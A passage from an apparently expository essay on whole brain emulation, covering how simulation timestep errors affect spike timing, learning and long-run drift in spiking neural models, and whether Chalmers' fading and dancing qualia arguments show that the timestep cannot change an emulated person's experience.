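A stronger result than error below the noise would be that the computed run stays close to an exact run of the same model from a slightly different start. Mathematicians call this shadowing. For example, suppose a quantity grows tenfold at every step and a computer adds an error of 0.001 each time. Starting from 0.1, the computer gets 1.001, 10.011 and 100.111, while the exact values are 1, 10 and 100, so the error grows to 0.111 in three steps. But an exact run that starts from 0.100111… goes through 1.00111…, 10.0111… and 100.111…, and the computed values stay within about 0.0001 of it at every later step.

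A theorem called the shadowing lemma guarantees such a course for certain smooth chaotic systems, in which errors in every direction either grow or shrink at some minimum rate. Networks of spiking neurons with a threshold and a reset do not meet its conditions. Cessac and Viéville emphasise that the reset is a discontinuity, so a tiny difference near the threshold can immediately become a large one, as in the earlier test of a single neuron.

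Shadowing fails for the regularly firing neuron from the earlier sections. Its exact interval between spikes is 13.863 milliseconds, but a simulation with exact integration and a step of 0.1 milliseconds gives 13.9. Changing the starting voltage alters only the first interval, so no exact solution for this neuron fires every 13.9 milliseconds, though a neuron with a drive of 19.975 millivolts instead of 20 would. The timestep has the same effect as an error of about 0.1 per cent in a parameter, and it is reasonable to judge it by the same standard as an error in measuring the brain.

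In Monteforte and Wolf's networks, a run that leaves one tube enters another, where it again converges on an exact course. It may therefore shadow a series of exact courses without following any one of them from beginning to end. Even shadowing a single exact course throughout wouldn't establish a statistical match, because that course could be one that the model allows but would almost never take, such as one in which many neurons fire in perfect unison.

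### When a small bias exceeds the noise

The noise criterion is inadequate for biased errors, because averaging over neurons reduces noise but not bias. If N neurons have independent errors of typical size σ, the error in their average is about σ/√N. But if the simulation shifts every neuron by b in the same direction, the average also shifts by b, regardless of N.

The same regular neuron should fire 72.13 times a second on average, but the simulation makes it fire 71.94 times. Suppose noise made its spikes as irregular as random, independent events, and the shortfall stayed the same. The number of spikes in a second would then vary by about 8.5, so nobody would notice a shortfall of 0.19. But 10,000 such neurons together would lose about 1,900 spikes out of 721,000, more than twice the roughly 850 by which their total would vary. Counting for longer, or over more neurons, makes the shortfall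 even larger relative to the noise.

Averaging works this well only if the neurons' noise is nearly independent. Engelken and colleagues found this in their balanced networks, where the average correlation between two neurons' spike counts fell in proportion to 1/N. The errors of a fixed-step simulation can be much more alike from neuron to neuron, because NEST always rounds spikes in the same direction. A common clock can also create artificial synchrony.

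Feedback may correct part of the bias. In Monteforte and Wolf's networks, the average firing rate depends mainly on the external drive, the strength of the connections and the membrane time constant. If rounding makes every neuron fire a little less, the neurons also inhibit each other less, and the rate rises again. The estimated shortfall of 1,900 spikes applies to neurons that don't interact, so a balanced network might lose far fewer. But feedback that stabilises the average rate may not correct the timing of the spikes.

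Timing matters where the cortex is much less noisy than usual. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* found that more than 70 per cent of the spikes in layer 4 during an object-locating task were tied to the moment of a touch, and their number varied almost as little as is theoretically possible. The pooled activity of a handful of neurons was enough to determine when the touch happened. *Encoding performance of cortical neurons critically depends on their morphological and neurophysiological properties* (2026) found that a population of only hundreds of neurons in the same layer can reliably reflect a single incoming spike to within a millisecond, even though each neuron is noisy. Nolte and colleagues' chaotic model also responded to signals from the thalamus, which relays sensory information to the cortex, with spikes that were briefly reliable to the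 millisecond.

The noise in a typical single neuron therefore can't determine how much error an emulation can tolerate. The emulation has to preserve what groups of neurons do reliably, including when a stimulus temporarily suppresses the chaos. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the average rounding delay of 0.05 milliseconds is small compared with a precision of one millisecond. These delays add up along a chain, so a signal that passes through ten neurons may arrive half a millisecond late. With a step of 1 millisecond, the average delay is already half a millisecond at a single neuron.

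Even though individual runs diverge, a builder can look for such biases by doing many runs at each timestep, with fresh noise in every run, and comparing the averages. For the single neuron above, whose shortfall is 44 times smaller than its noise, this would take several thousand one-second runs. Averaging over many neurons reduces the number of runs needed, but only for biases that those neurons share. A different test shows whether a small disturbance dies out or grows. *Firing rate homeostasis counteracts changes in stability of recurrent neural networks*, a study of synapse loss in Alzheimer's disease, delays one input spike by half a millisecond and measures how similar the network's activity still is ten seconds later.

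Removing the bias can be easier than detecting it. Recording spike times between ticks removes almost all of it. A simulator that can deliver spikes only at ticks could instead round their times up or down at random. If the example neuron's interval had a 37 per cent chance of becoming 13.8 milliseconds and a 63 per cent chance of becoming 13.9, it would average 13.863, the exact value. Individual spikes would be no more accurate, but their errors would be independent and average out like the brain's own noise.

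## How small must the step be for a brain's functions to survive?

The timestep must be short enough for each brain function's timing precision, which varies at least a hundred-thousandfold across functions. An average delay of 0.05 milliseconds, for example, can be harmless in one part of a brain but ruinous in another.

| Function | Timing that matters (ms) | The same in steps of 0.1 ms |
|---|---|---|
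| Electric sense of some fish | under 0.001 | under 0.01 |
| Human sound localisation | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Registering a touch in the cortex | about 1 | 10 |
| Learning from the order of spikes | about 20, with a jump at zero | 200 |
| Signalling by firing rate | 100, for example | 1,000 |

Functions that depend on firing rates are the safest. Suppose a neuron fires ten times a second and its targets respond to the number of spikes in each 100-millisecond window. Rounding spike times to the timestep changes that number only when it moves a spike across the edge of a window. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, this happens at about one window edge in 2,000.

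### Hearing where a sound comes from

A sound from the left reaches the left ear first. *Microseconds Matter* (Carr and MacLeod, 2010) puts the useful range of these differences in arrival time at about 0.6 milliseconds for humans, whose heads are large, and 0.15 milliseconds for gerbils. Humans can detect differences of only 0.01 to 0.02 milliseconds (*Time Is of the Essence*), which correspond to one or two degrees of direction, even though a single spike can last a hundred times as long.

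On a 0.1-millisecond grid, two spikes 0.01 milliseconds apart fall on the same tick nine times out of ten. Otherwise, they fall 0.1 milliseconds apart. If the spikes carry the timing of a sound at each ear, that gap would make the sound seem to come from about ten degrees to one side.

The grid also distorts the circuit that compares when a sound reaches each ear. In the standard account, signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays to neurons that fire when both signals arrive together. A neuron whose left path is 0.04 milliseconds slower than its right responds best to sounds that reach the left ear 0.04 milliseconds before the right. If delays must be whole numbers of steps, the simulation rounds this difference to zero. Only seven delay differences remain between 0 and 0.6 milliseconds, and a neuron's preferred direction can be wrong by about five degrees. Listening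 for longer doesn't reduce the error, because it is the same every time.

Timing within a step also matters because these brainstem neurons are very sensitive to differences in how quickly the excitation from each ear rises, as Jercog, Svirskis and colleagues (2010) found in *Asymmetric Excitatory Synaptic Dynamics Underlie Interaural Time Difference Processing*.

Weakly electric fish need even finer timing. They generate an electric field around themselves and detect nearby animals by how they distort it. Babineau, Lewis and Longtin (2007) note in *Spatial Acuity and Prey Detection in Weakly Electric Fish* that the fish can discriminate time intervals of less than a microsecond in behavioural tests, which makes a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds more than a hundred times too coarse.

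### Many imprecise neurons

According to *Time Is of the Essence*, the timing of a single auditory-nerve fibre varies by about 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds, roughly ten times the difference a listener can detect. This gap suggests that the brain combines signals from many fibres. Fischer and Seidl (2014) calculated in *Resolution of interaural time differences in the avian sound localization circuit* that, for very low-pitched sounds, single neurons in a bird's brainstem cannot resolve the timing differences that naturally occur between the ears. Bats can discriminate timing differences of microseconds. *Neural timing of stimulus events with microsecond precision* (Luo, Macias and colleagues, 2018) traced this precision to neurons firing in synchrony, and found that the combined signal was more precise when more neurons fired together.

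Combining fibres also protects against rounding. Suppose each fibre's spike time varies independently by 0.15 milliseconds. Averaging the difference between the ears over 450 pairs of fibres reduces the uncertainty to 0.01 milliseconds. If the simulation rounds every spike to a 0.1-millisecond grid, the same precision requires about 467 pairs. The natural variation spreads the spikes over several ticks, so a small shift in the sound's timing changes how many land on each tick.

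A coarse grid therefore doesn't necessarily erase the information from the ears. But this protection works only if the model includes the variation, and it doesn't correct the rounded delays. It would also help an emulated electric fish much less, because the fish's nervous system removes most of the variation. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* attributes the removal to specialised receptors, gap junctions, delay paths and coincidence-detecting neurons.

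The builder of a human emulation could record spike times that fall between steps and allow delays that aren't whole numbers of steps. Alternatively, the builder could simulate the auditory brainstem with a step of about a microsecond and the rest of the brain with a longer one.

### Three inputs in one step

Learning is harder to protect, because a timing error can leave a lasting change in a synapse. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, a synapse strengthens if its input arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if the input arrives shortly after. In the version that Brette and colleagues tested, an input s milliseconds away from the neuron's nearest spike changes the synapse's strength by

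+0.005 e^(−s/20) if the input came first

−0.00525 e^(−s/20) if the spike came first

Both changes are fractions of the synapse's maximum strength. For most pairs of spikes, rounding has little effect. If the input comes 5 milliseconds before the spike, moving it by 0.1 milliseconds alters the change in strength by only half a per cent. But if the input and the spike are almost simultaneous, a much smaller shift can reverse their order, so that the synapse gains 0.5 per cent of its maximum strength instead of losing 0.525 per cent.

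Brette and colleagues describe how this mistake arises in a fixed-step simulation. Suppose a neuron is at 0.85 on a scale where the threshold is 1, and each input adds 0.1. Three inputs arrive within one step, after 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 milliseconds. With exact timing, the second input makes the neuron fire. The first two synapses strengthen and the third weakens, because its input came too late to contribute. The fixed-step program moves all three inputs to the end of the step and adds them together, which puts the neuron above threshold. All three inputs then count as causes of the spike, so all three synapses strengthen.

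An input that arrives after the spike but within the same step counts as having come before it. The opposite never happens, so these errors don't average out as random noise does.

### A thousand synapses for a thousand seconds

Brette and colleagues measured how the step size affected a leaky neuron with 1,000 plastic synapses, each receiving about five random spikes a second. Each run simulated 1,000 seconds with the same inputs. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the neuron fired about 10 per cent more often on average than in the event-driven run. Its rate approached the event-driven value only when the step was cut to 0.001 milliseconds.

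The distribution of synaptic strengths also depended on the method and the step size, and changing the precision made some synapses stronger and others weaker. In the earlier test without plasticity, the firing statistics had stayed the same.

A rough calculation suggests why the effect is so large. The neuron receives five inputs per millisecond. When one of them makes it fire, on average half a step remains, and another quarter of an input arrives in that time. So about once every four spikes, the program strengthens a synapse it should weaken. That seems negligible, since about 100 inputs arrive in the 20 milliseconds before each spike and another 100 in the 20 milliseconds after.

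But the rule's two effects nearly cancel. If the inputs are unrelated to the spike, the 100 inputs before it add about 0.5 to the total strength and the 100 after it subtract about 0.525, for a net loss of 0.025 per spike. Each misplaced input adds an error of about 0.010. This averages 0.0026 per spike, which offsets a tenth of the loss. The estimate leaves out the inputs that caused the spike, so it can't predict the firing rate, but the error is in the right direction.

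The test is demanding, and it doesn't show that every learning brain needs a step of 0.001 milliseconds. It used one neuron, inputs that raise the voltage instantly, and a rule that switches abruptly from strengthening to weakening. Real synapses may switch less abruptly. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, a study of a detailed cortex model, used a rule based on calcium and applied an STDP rule only for comparison. Calcium rises and falls gradually, so a shift of a few hundredths of a millisecond should make less difference. Even under the abrupt rule, recording spike times between steps would preserve the order of the inputs.

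Errors in what a network has learned could also fail to show up in its overall statistics. Morrison (2007) simulated plasticity in large balanced networks, where the distribution of synaptic strengths reached an equilibrium while individual synapses kept changing. Two runs could therefore have the same distribution but different strong synapses. If memories depend on which synapses are strong, an emulated person could have the wrong memories even if their brain's overall statistics looked normal.

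### The steps in use today

Most of the large spiking models whose timestep is known use one of 0.1 milliseconds. According to *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck*, the simulator NEST typically updates neurons at that interval.

The best-known model of a whole fly brain comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It consists of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, connected according to electron-microscope images of a real brain, and runs on the simulator Brian2. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, lists the model's step as 0.1 milliseconds. Every spike takes 1.8 milliseconds, or 18 steps, to affect its targets, so the order of updates within a step can't matter.

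Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on flies, such as which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis to feed. The model got 91 per cent of them right, or 84 per cent without one large set of tests in which most of the neurons had no effect. When they made every synapse 30 per cent weaker and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, about 90 per cent of the predictions stayed the same. For the regular neuron in the earlier sections, a step of 0.1 milliseconds had the same effect as changing its drive by about 0.1 per cent. Errors that small are unlikely to matter for predictions this robust.

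But these tests don't require precise timing. Most of them ask whether a neuron becomes active, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's absolute firing rates or precise dynamics to be accurate. The model omits gap junctions and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and its neurons are silent without input. Each run lasts one second, and the strengths of the synapses stay fixed. *From perception to valence*, a later study of how flies respond to sweetness, used the same model with 30 one-second runs per experiment.

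In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), Wang, Theilman and colleagues moved the model to twelve of Intel's brain-inspired chips. An intermediate version used Euler's rule with a step of 0.1 milliseconds. Random input made the spike times differ between runs, so the team compared each neuron's average firing rate instead.

Ye's October 2026 version runs 166,700 neurons on a single programmable chip, with the same step. It includes the fly's nerve cord, which corresponds to a spinal cord, and computes 100 milliseconds of activity in about 87 milliseconds. That is fast enough to connect the model to a body in real time, which Ye leaves for future work. Other researchers have built simulated fly bodies that walk and fly, but Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that linking brain models to bodies and environments is not yet standard practice.

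To fit the neurons on the chip, Ye stored some of their states less precisely. Only 42 per cent of the spikes then matched those of the more precise version, but the correlation in population activity stayed above 0.99. The chip also had to recognise handwritten digits from the activity of selected neurons, and none of its 10,000 answers changed. Both tests compared two versions of the same model, so they don't measure how closely either resembles a fly.

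The largest recent simulation of detailed neurons covers the mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A Japanese-American team ran it in 2025 on the supercomputer Fugaku, using a simulator called Neulite. The model represents each neuron's branches and the electrical signals across its membrane, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He described the result as evidence that such simulations are technically feasible, and said that biological realism would take much more experimental data and model building.

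None of these simulations has shown a human-like mind. They successfully simulated particular circuits for short periods with a step of 0.1 milliseconds, so we can't tell from them which step a human emulation would need.

### Halving the step

Builders usually choose a step by running the model with one step, running it again with half that step, and comparing the results. If anything relevant changes, they halve the step again and repeat until halving makes no relevant difference.

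When the step is halved, the rest of the model has to stay the same. A delay of 1.8 milliseconds takes 18 steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so it must become 36 steps of 0.05 milliseconds. If a neuron receives random outside spikes at a certain rate, the average number per step must halve. A learning rule that acts once per step would also need adjusting, or the second emulation would learn twice as fast.

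A builder who keeps halving the step can easily stop too early. If the step starts at 1 millisecond, the regular neuron from the earlier sections still fires every 14 milliseconds after two halvings. The error begins to show only at the third, when the interval drops to 13.875 milliseconds. A separate run that records spikes between ticks would reveal the error at once.

Since individual runs diverge anyway, the builder should compare distributions over many runs, including those of firing rates, correlations between neurons and the network's response to a sudden disturbance. The builder needs to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, and do enough runs to rule out anything larger. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a test with too few runs can miss a real one.

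The effect of step size on learning needs a separate test. Copies with different steps could start from the same state, receive the same training and then take the same memory tests. Comparing individual synapses may also help, but noise alone will make some of them differ, so the differences have to be measured against those between copies with the same step.

The last comparison is of behaviour, which is unreliable alone because a network's score can improve even when its internal activity is badly disrupted. Ye also tried a cruder number format, tuned to recognise digits accurately. It suppressed 63 per cent of the network's spikes and reduced the correlation in population activity to 0.41 at best. It changed 987 of the 10,000 answers, yet the proportion of correct answers rose slightly, from 86.9 to 87.8 per cent.

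Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations. They call for tests of behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as predictions of neural activity. The halving test can't replace these, because it compares a model only with itself. If the model lacks a necessary chemical signal, every step size will give the same wrong answer.

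Researchers also can't yet compare an emulation with the original brain spike by spike. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method can record single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

### Years of simulated life

A test lasting seconds or minutes can miss errors that build up slowly over the decades of a person's life. Suppose the timestep makes a group of synapses stronger by 0.01 per cent of their original strength every 1,000 seconds. Nobody would notice this in a test the length of Brette and colleagues', but after a year the synapses would have more than four times their original strength, unless something in the model opposed the change.

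A brain has mechanisms that keep its activity within bounds, and a good emulation would include them. They might correct the drift completely, or they might keep the average firing rate normal while the drift continued to alter particular memories or habits. A short test can't distinguish these possibilities if the correction takes weeks.

Rare events are a separate problem because ruling them out takes long tests. If an emulation runs for 1,000 seconds without a seizure, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with an average of one seizure every five or six minutes. The test has to last about three times as long as the average interval it is meant to rule out. Showing that seizures occur less than once a year on average would take about three years of simulated life without one.

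A builder can accumulate those three years quickly by running many copies, for example 1,000 copies for a little over a day each. But this works only if the risk doesn't depend on how long an emulation has been running. If seizures begin after synapses have slowly strengthened for years, these short tests will miss them. Starting some copies from states artificially aged by the expected drift could help, but only if the builder already knows which drift to expect.

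Long runs also require a lot of computation. In *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, simulating ten minutes with plastic synapses took 2.35 million core hours (hours of work by one processor core). At that rate, a simulated year would occupy a million cores for about 14 years, and the halving test would require at least one more run with twice as many steps. Faster computers will shorten the runs, but the years of a life must still be simulated one after another, because what an emulated person learns in the second year depends on how the first year changed their synapses.

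## If the function is preserved, could the experience still differ?

Suppose a builder has done all these tests, and the timestep makes no difference to anything the emulated person is likely to say, do or learn. The builder still can't tell by comparing runs whether the person sees paler colours than the original did, or has any experience at all. That question needs a different kind of argument, and the best-known one comes from Chalmers. According to his principle of organisational invariance, any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a level of detail fine enough to determine their behaviour, have exactly the same kind of experience.

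The systems must also be in corresponding states. A sleeping twin may have the same organisation as his waking brother, but their experiences differ. Chalmers accepts that people can imagine a perfect functional copy without any experience, but he argues that no such copy could exist in the actual world. He claims to show that the alternatives are implausible, but not to prove his view.

### Qualia that fade and dance

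Suppose the principle is false, and a robot with the same organisation as Chalmers has no experience because its brain consists of silicon chips. Chalmers imagines a series of people between himself and the robot, each with slightly more neurons replaced by chips that do the same job. Along the series, experience must either vanish all at once or fade gradually. If it vanishes all at once, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, could eliminate all of a person's vivid experience. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature has such an abrupt break.

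If experience fades, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees faint pink instead of bright red and feels a twinge instead of a throbbing headache. But Joe has the same organisation as Chalmers, so he still says that the uniforms are bright red and that his head is throbbing. He is rational and nothing in his brain is malfunctioning, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Experience also fades in ordinary life, such as when people fall asleep, but then their functioning changes too.

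The philosopher John Searle suggested that someone like Joe might know he was going blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice say that he saw a red object. Chalmers replies that the thought "I'm going blind" would have to correspond to something in Joe's brain. Joe's brain is doing exactly what it would do if he were enjoying the game, so nothing in it corresponds to the extra thought.

The fading argument leaves open whether the robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red, because the robot could still be right about how vivid and varied its experiences are. Chalmers therefore adds the dancing qualia argument. If replacing his whole brain a tenth at a time turns red into blue, at least one step must make a noticeable difference, since ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to such a large one. Chalmers imagines installing the chips for that tenth next to the neurons, with a switch that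 selects which circuit affects the rest of his brain. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple on his desk changes from looking red to looking blue, or back. But his functional organisation stays the same, so he isn't startled and says nothing. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a change.

### Changing the step during a run

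Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014) applies similar reasoning to whole brain emulation. According to a summary by IEET, a technology think tank, he first imagines a computer model with a counterpart for every relevant part of a brain, then imagines reaching that model by transferring the brain to the computer piece by piece.

Neither version of the argument is about timesteps, but the dancing qualia argument can be adapted to them. Suppose an emulated person is looking at a red uniform while the builder switches the simulation back and forth between a step of 0.1 milliseconds and one of 0.01. Every tick of the coarser clock is also a tick of the finer one, so the program can keep all the voltages as they are. A spike due to arrive in 1 millisecond moves from ten slots ahead to a hundred. The finer step takes ten times as many updates, so the builder slows the coarser run to keep the speed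 in clock time the same. The argument is then:

1. The switch preserves the emulation's functional organisation.
2. If the two steps produced different experiences, the person's experience would change back and forth without the person being able to notice or report it.
3. Such a gap between experience and judgement is implausible.

Therefore, the person's experience doesn't depend on which of the two steps the program uses.

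This conclusion applies only to the choice between timesteps. If no stepped computation had any experience, both runs would lack it, and switching between them would not change any experience. Chalmers's original argument is more relevant to that possibility. His replacement chips convert incoming signals into digital form and compute on them, and a digital chip computes in steps. Switching between the neurons and the chips therefore also switches between a continuous process and a stepped one.

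Chalmers replaces only a small part of the brain because replacing half of it might create a new person, who couldn't be expected to notice a change. The builder can address this worry by changing the timestep only in the visual cortex, since different parts of a simulation can use different timesteps.

### Does the switch preserve function?

In Chalmers's example, everything after the flip happens exactly as it would have without the flip, but changing the timestep alters what happens next. With exact integration, ten updates of 0.01 milliseconds change a neuron's voltage by the same amount as one update of 0.1 milliseconds, so the rule between spikes is the same. But the run with the smaller step checks ten times as often whether the voltage has reached the threshold, so the regular neuron from the earlier sections fires every 13.87 milliseconds instead of every 13.9. In a network, such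 differences soon lead to different spikes. A few seconds after the change, the person might be thinking about the score instead of the uniforms.

Whether this breaks the argument depends on what counts as the same organisation. For a noisy brain, the rules in Chalmers's definition can give the probabilities of each component's next state. Two runs can then have the same organisation but take different courses, just as two fair dice have the same probabilities but can land differently. On this reading, a statistical match is enough if it covers the network's internal states and responses. There is some reason to think a short enough timestep can achieve this. Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist, notes that discrete versions of chaotic systems keep useful properties such as rapid divergence, up to a limit that depends on the timestep. But Fekete and Edelman, discussed in the next section,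 argue that a digital simulation matches a network of neurons only partially at best.

The principle applies only to corresponding states, so once the two runs have diverged, it no longer implies that they have the same experience at the same moment. It implies only that either run would have the other's experience if it were in the other's state. But if the step itself made red look paler, the change would begin at the flip, when both runs start from the same saved state. Izhikevich and Edelman's model took about 400 milliseconds to diverge after a single extra spike, and a change of step disturbs many neurons, so the runs might not stay close long enough to contain a complete experience.

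Divergence also affects what it means for the person not to notice. The person might happen to say "that's odd" just after a flip, but the argument requires only that this is no more likely then than at any other time. A builder could check by asking the person whether anything had changed after each of 1,000 real flips and 1,000 sham ones, in which the step stayed the same. If the person reported changes more often after the real flips, the step would have affected function, and the builder would need a shorter one. If the reports were equally common, the builder would learn nothing from them about the step or about whether it had changed the person's experience.

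A living brain undergoes small disturbances of this kind all the time. Ion channels, the pores that let sodium and potassium through a neuron's membrane, open and close partly at random. When a single channel opens, it shifts the neuron's voltage slightly, which may make the neuron spike earlier. If the brain is chaotic, that may eventually lead to different activity across the whole brain. We wouldn't conclude from this that the person's experience of red had changed, or that they had stopped being conscious. They would go on to have one of the many streams of experience they might have had anyway.

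Chalmers also points out that the positions and atomic makeup of the molecules in a brain change constantly while its neurons keep functioning in the same way. If experience depended on such details, our qualia might be changing all the time without our noticing.

The comparison with an ion channel is imperfect because a channel opening is a single event, while a change of step affects every neuron for as long as it lasts and may push them all in the same direction. A change in body temperature is a closer comparison because it alters the speed of all the channels at once. People with a slight fever still have ordinary experiences, but a high fever can cause delirium. The regular neuron's firing rate differs by about 0.2 per cent between the two steps, so the switch does not strictly preserve function. A builder can make the error very small by recording spike times between ticks.

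### Would the person notice the change?

*Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, 1998) argues that a person's experience could change without the person experiencing the change. In its example, a man called Bob has a switch between his own visual cortex and a silicon copy. He sees an apple as red with his own cortex and as blue with the copy. To notice a change, Bob would have to compare the blue he sees now with the red he saw before. But the paper argues that remembering a colour uses some of the same parts of the brain as seeing it. After the switch to the copy, those parts are silicon, so Bob remembers the apple as blue too.

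They also imagine replacing the whole brain instantly and destroying the old one. The silicon brain would be in the same physical state even if the original had never existed, so the original's experiences can't make the silicon brain notice anything.

This objection fits an emulation even better than it fits Bob. A program that continues from a saved state with a new step doesn't need a record of the old one. From that state, the run would continue in exactly the same way if the program had always used the new step. When the person recalls how the uniform looked a minute ago, the program computes that memory with the new step too. In *Presentism, eternalism, and phenomenal change*, Pelczar (2010) argues, conversely, that an experience can have the quality of change at a time when its phenomenal properties aren't changing.

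The objection explains why the person wouldn't notice, but it doesn't rule out that the colours changed. Van Heuveln and colleagues suggest that the switch might alternate between two individuals, each with its own experiences, although they advise against arguing about how many individuals there are. For an emulation, this would mean that changing one number in the program's settings replaces one subject with another who has the same memories and plans. That is possible, but it seems at least as strange as one person failing to notice the change.

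The argument also works without memory. Suppose the builder uses a finer timestep only for the neurons that respond to the left half of the visual field, while the person looks at an evenly red wall. If the finer step made red more vivid, the left half of the wall would look more vivid than the right half at the same moment. The person would still judge the wall to be evenly red, so they would be wrong about a present experience rather than a past one.

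This version assumes that each part of the visual cortex contributes its own part of the experience. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, defends an alternative he calls neural holism, in which activity in one group of neurons produces experience only as part of a pattern that spans much of the brain. A neural holist could say that changing the timestep in half the visual cortex wouldn't change half the experience.

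If the emulation were conscious at one timestep and unconscious at the other, the person would also fail to notice the unconscious periods, because nobody would be there to register them. Mogensen makes this point about ordinary consciousness, which some researchers suggest consists of separate frames with gaps between them. The dancing argument is therefore more persuasive when the person remains conscious throughout.

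None of this shows that the principle is false. Van Heuveln and colleagues say only that Chalmers needs a different argument for it. Mogensen notes that Chalmers once considered the dancing argument stronger than the fading one but now prefers the fading one.

### Should we trust what the person says?

Both arguments assume that rational people are rarely wrong about their own experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) argues that the people Chalmers wants to convince have no reason to accept this about Joe. They already doubt the robot's claims to be conscious, and the same claims are equally doubtful when made by someone only slightly closer to the human end of the series. The doubters could extend their trust in humans towards the robot, or their distrust of the robot towards the human end, and nothing in the example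 favours either choice.

Schwitzgebel adds that Joe's mistake would be easy to explain. In a deliberately crude model, one part of the brain monitors experience by querying the others. If it queries a silicon visual cortex about an experience of red, it receives the same signal as it would from a biological one, whether or not the experience is occurring. Similarly, if a device made a red tree's light green before it reached someone's eyes, they would say that the tree was green even if their sight was excellent.

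The same is true of the timestep, because the parts of the emulation that produce its reports receive nearly the same spikes at either step. The person would say "bright red" whether or not the step affected the experience. Chalmers could reply that Joe's introspection isn't malfunctioning, since it works just as Chalmers's own does. But according to Mogensen, Ned Block objects that this begs the question by assuming that only a functional difference can count as a malfunction.

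This seriously weakens the argument as a reply to anyone who already has a reason to think the timestep matters. Integrated information theory, for example, bases consciousness on a system's physical causal structure, and *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) says the theory is committed to possibilities that the fading and dancing qualia arguments are meant to rule out.

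Anyone who claims that the timestep could change the experience needs to give a reason. Those who doubt that silicon can be conscious can point to the chemistry it lacks. But two runs of an emulation with different timesteps use the same chips and the same model of the brain, and differ only in how many intermediate values the computer calculates. Unless some theory gives those values a role in producing experience, it is arbitrary to suppose that they change it. Chalmers's argument doesn't directly cover a copy that runs much faster or slower than the original, but he thinks it would likewise be arbitrary for speed to invert qualia when nothing else could.

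Even if the person's reports are reliable, the argument excludes only differences large enough to notice. Chalmers concedes that it can't rule out a very mild change, such as one from dark red to a slightly darker red, or a change at the edge of vision where the person isn't paying attention. In Schwitzgebel's everyday example, someone sees a slightly different shade of maroon after a blink and doesn't realise it.

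The experience might differ in its fine structure without the person noticing. Lee argues in *Consciousness & Continuity* that when an experience seems to change perfectly gradually, such as hearing a steadily rising pitch, we can't tell by introspection whether it is continuous or consists of discrete stages. A person's report that the pitch rose smoothly therefore wouldn't show that the experience was continuous, whether the person is emulated or biological.

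### From 0.01 to 20 milliseconds

The switching argument applies only while function stays nearly the same, and a long enough step will disrupt that function. A builder who kept doubling the step would go from 0.01 milliseconds to 20 in about eleven doublings. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, a forum post about a stepped emulation, avoids this problem by assuming a step fine enough to capture the brain's exact function.

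The table shows what would happen to the regular neuron, if it is integrated exactly and its spikes fall on the ticks, and to a signal that passes through ten connections, each with a 1-millisecond delay. A connection's delay can't be shorter than the step.

| Step (ms) | Regular neuron's spikes per second | Total delay over ten connections (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72.1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 71.9 | 10 |
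| 1 | 71.4 | 10 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 200 |

With a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds, the emulated person may already misjudge where sounds come from. At 1 millisecond, the cortex can no longer register the exact moment of a touch. At 5 milliseconds, signals take several times too long to arrive. At 20 milliseconds, no neuron can fire more than 50 times a second, and all the inputs within a step count as simultaneous, although in the regular neuron an input from the start of that interval should have lost 86 per cent of its effect by the end. A learning rule that depends on the order of spikes would miss most of the differences it is meant to detect. It is hard to believe such an emulation could hold a conversation, although nobody has run this series on an emulated brain. The numerical method also matters, since with Euler's rule and a step of 10 milliseconds, the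 regular neuron would fire 100 times a second instead of 50.

Functionalists expect experience to change in whatever way function does. If the emulated person could no longer tell two shades apart, the shades would look the same to them. If only the brainstem's timing went wrong, sounds would seem to come from a different direction but would be no fainter. If the whole network fell silent, or locked into a rhythm like that of a major seizure, experience would presumably stop. These changes are more like ordinary drowsiness than Joe's condition, because function and experience deteriorate together.

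The person's reports might be a poor guide to this decline. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers doesn't regard such cases as counterexamples, because the patients' ability to form beliefs is impaired. An emulation with a long timestep might have a similar impairment and insist that everything looked normal, so the builder would have to test what it could see and remember.

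### Can a small change in the step end experience suddenly?

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that Chalmers dismisses sudden disappearance too quickly. A system usually spends most of its time near stable states, and an infinitesimal change in its parts can make a stable state disappear. Mogensen describes their example, in which the vividness of experience, H, obeys

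dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

L depends on the number of active neurons. When L is slightly above −0.25, vividness (H) can remain steady at about 0.71. When L is slightly below −0.25, zero is the only stable value, so H falls to zero.

Mogensen replies that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. H also passes through every value between 0.71 and zero, and the equation alone doesn't determine whether that takes a moment or a year. If the person's function stayed the same while H fell, they would for a time be in Joe's position, having a faint experience but describing it as vivid. The example therefore doesn't avoid fading qualia, although it might make them brief.

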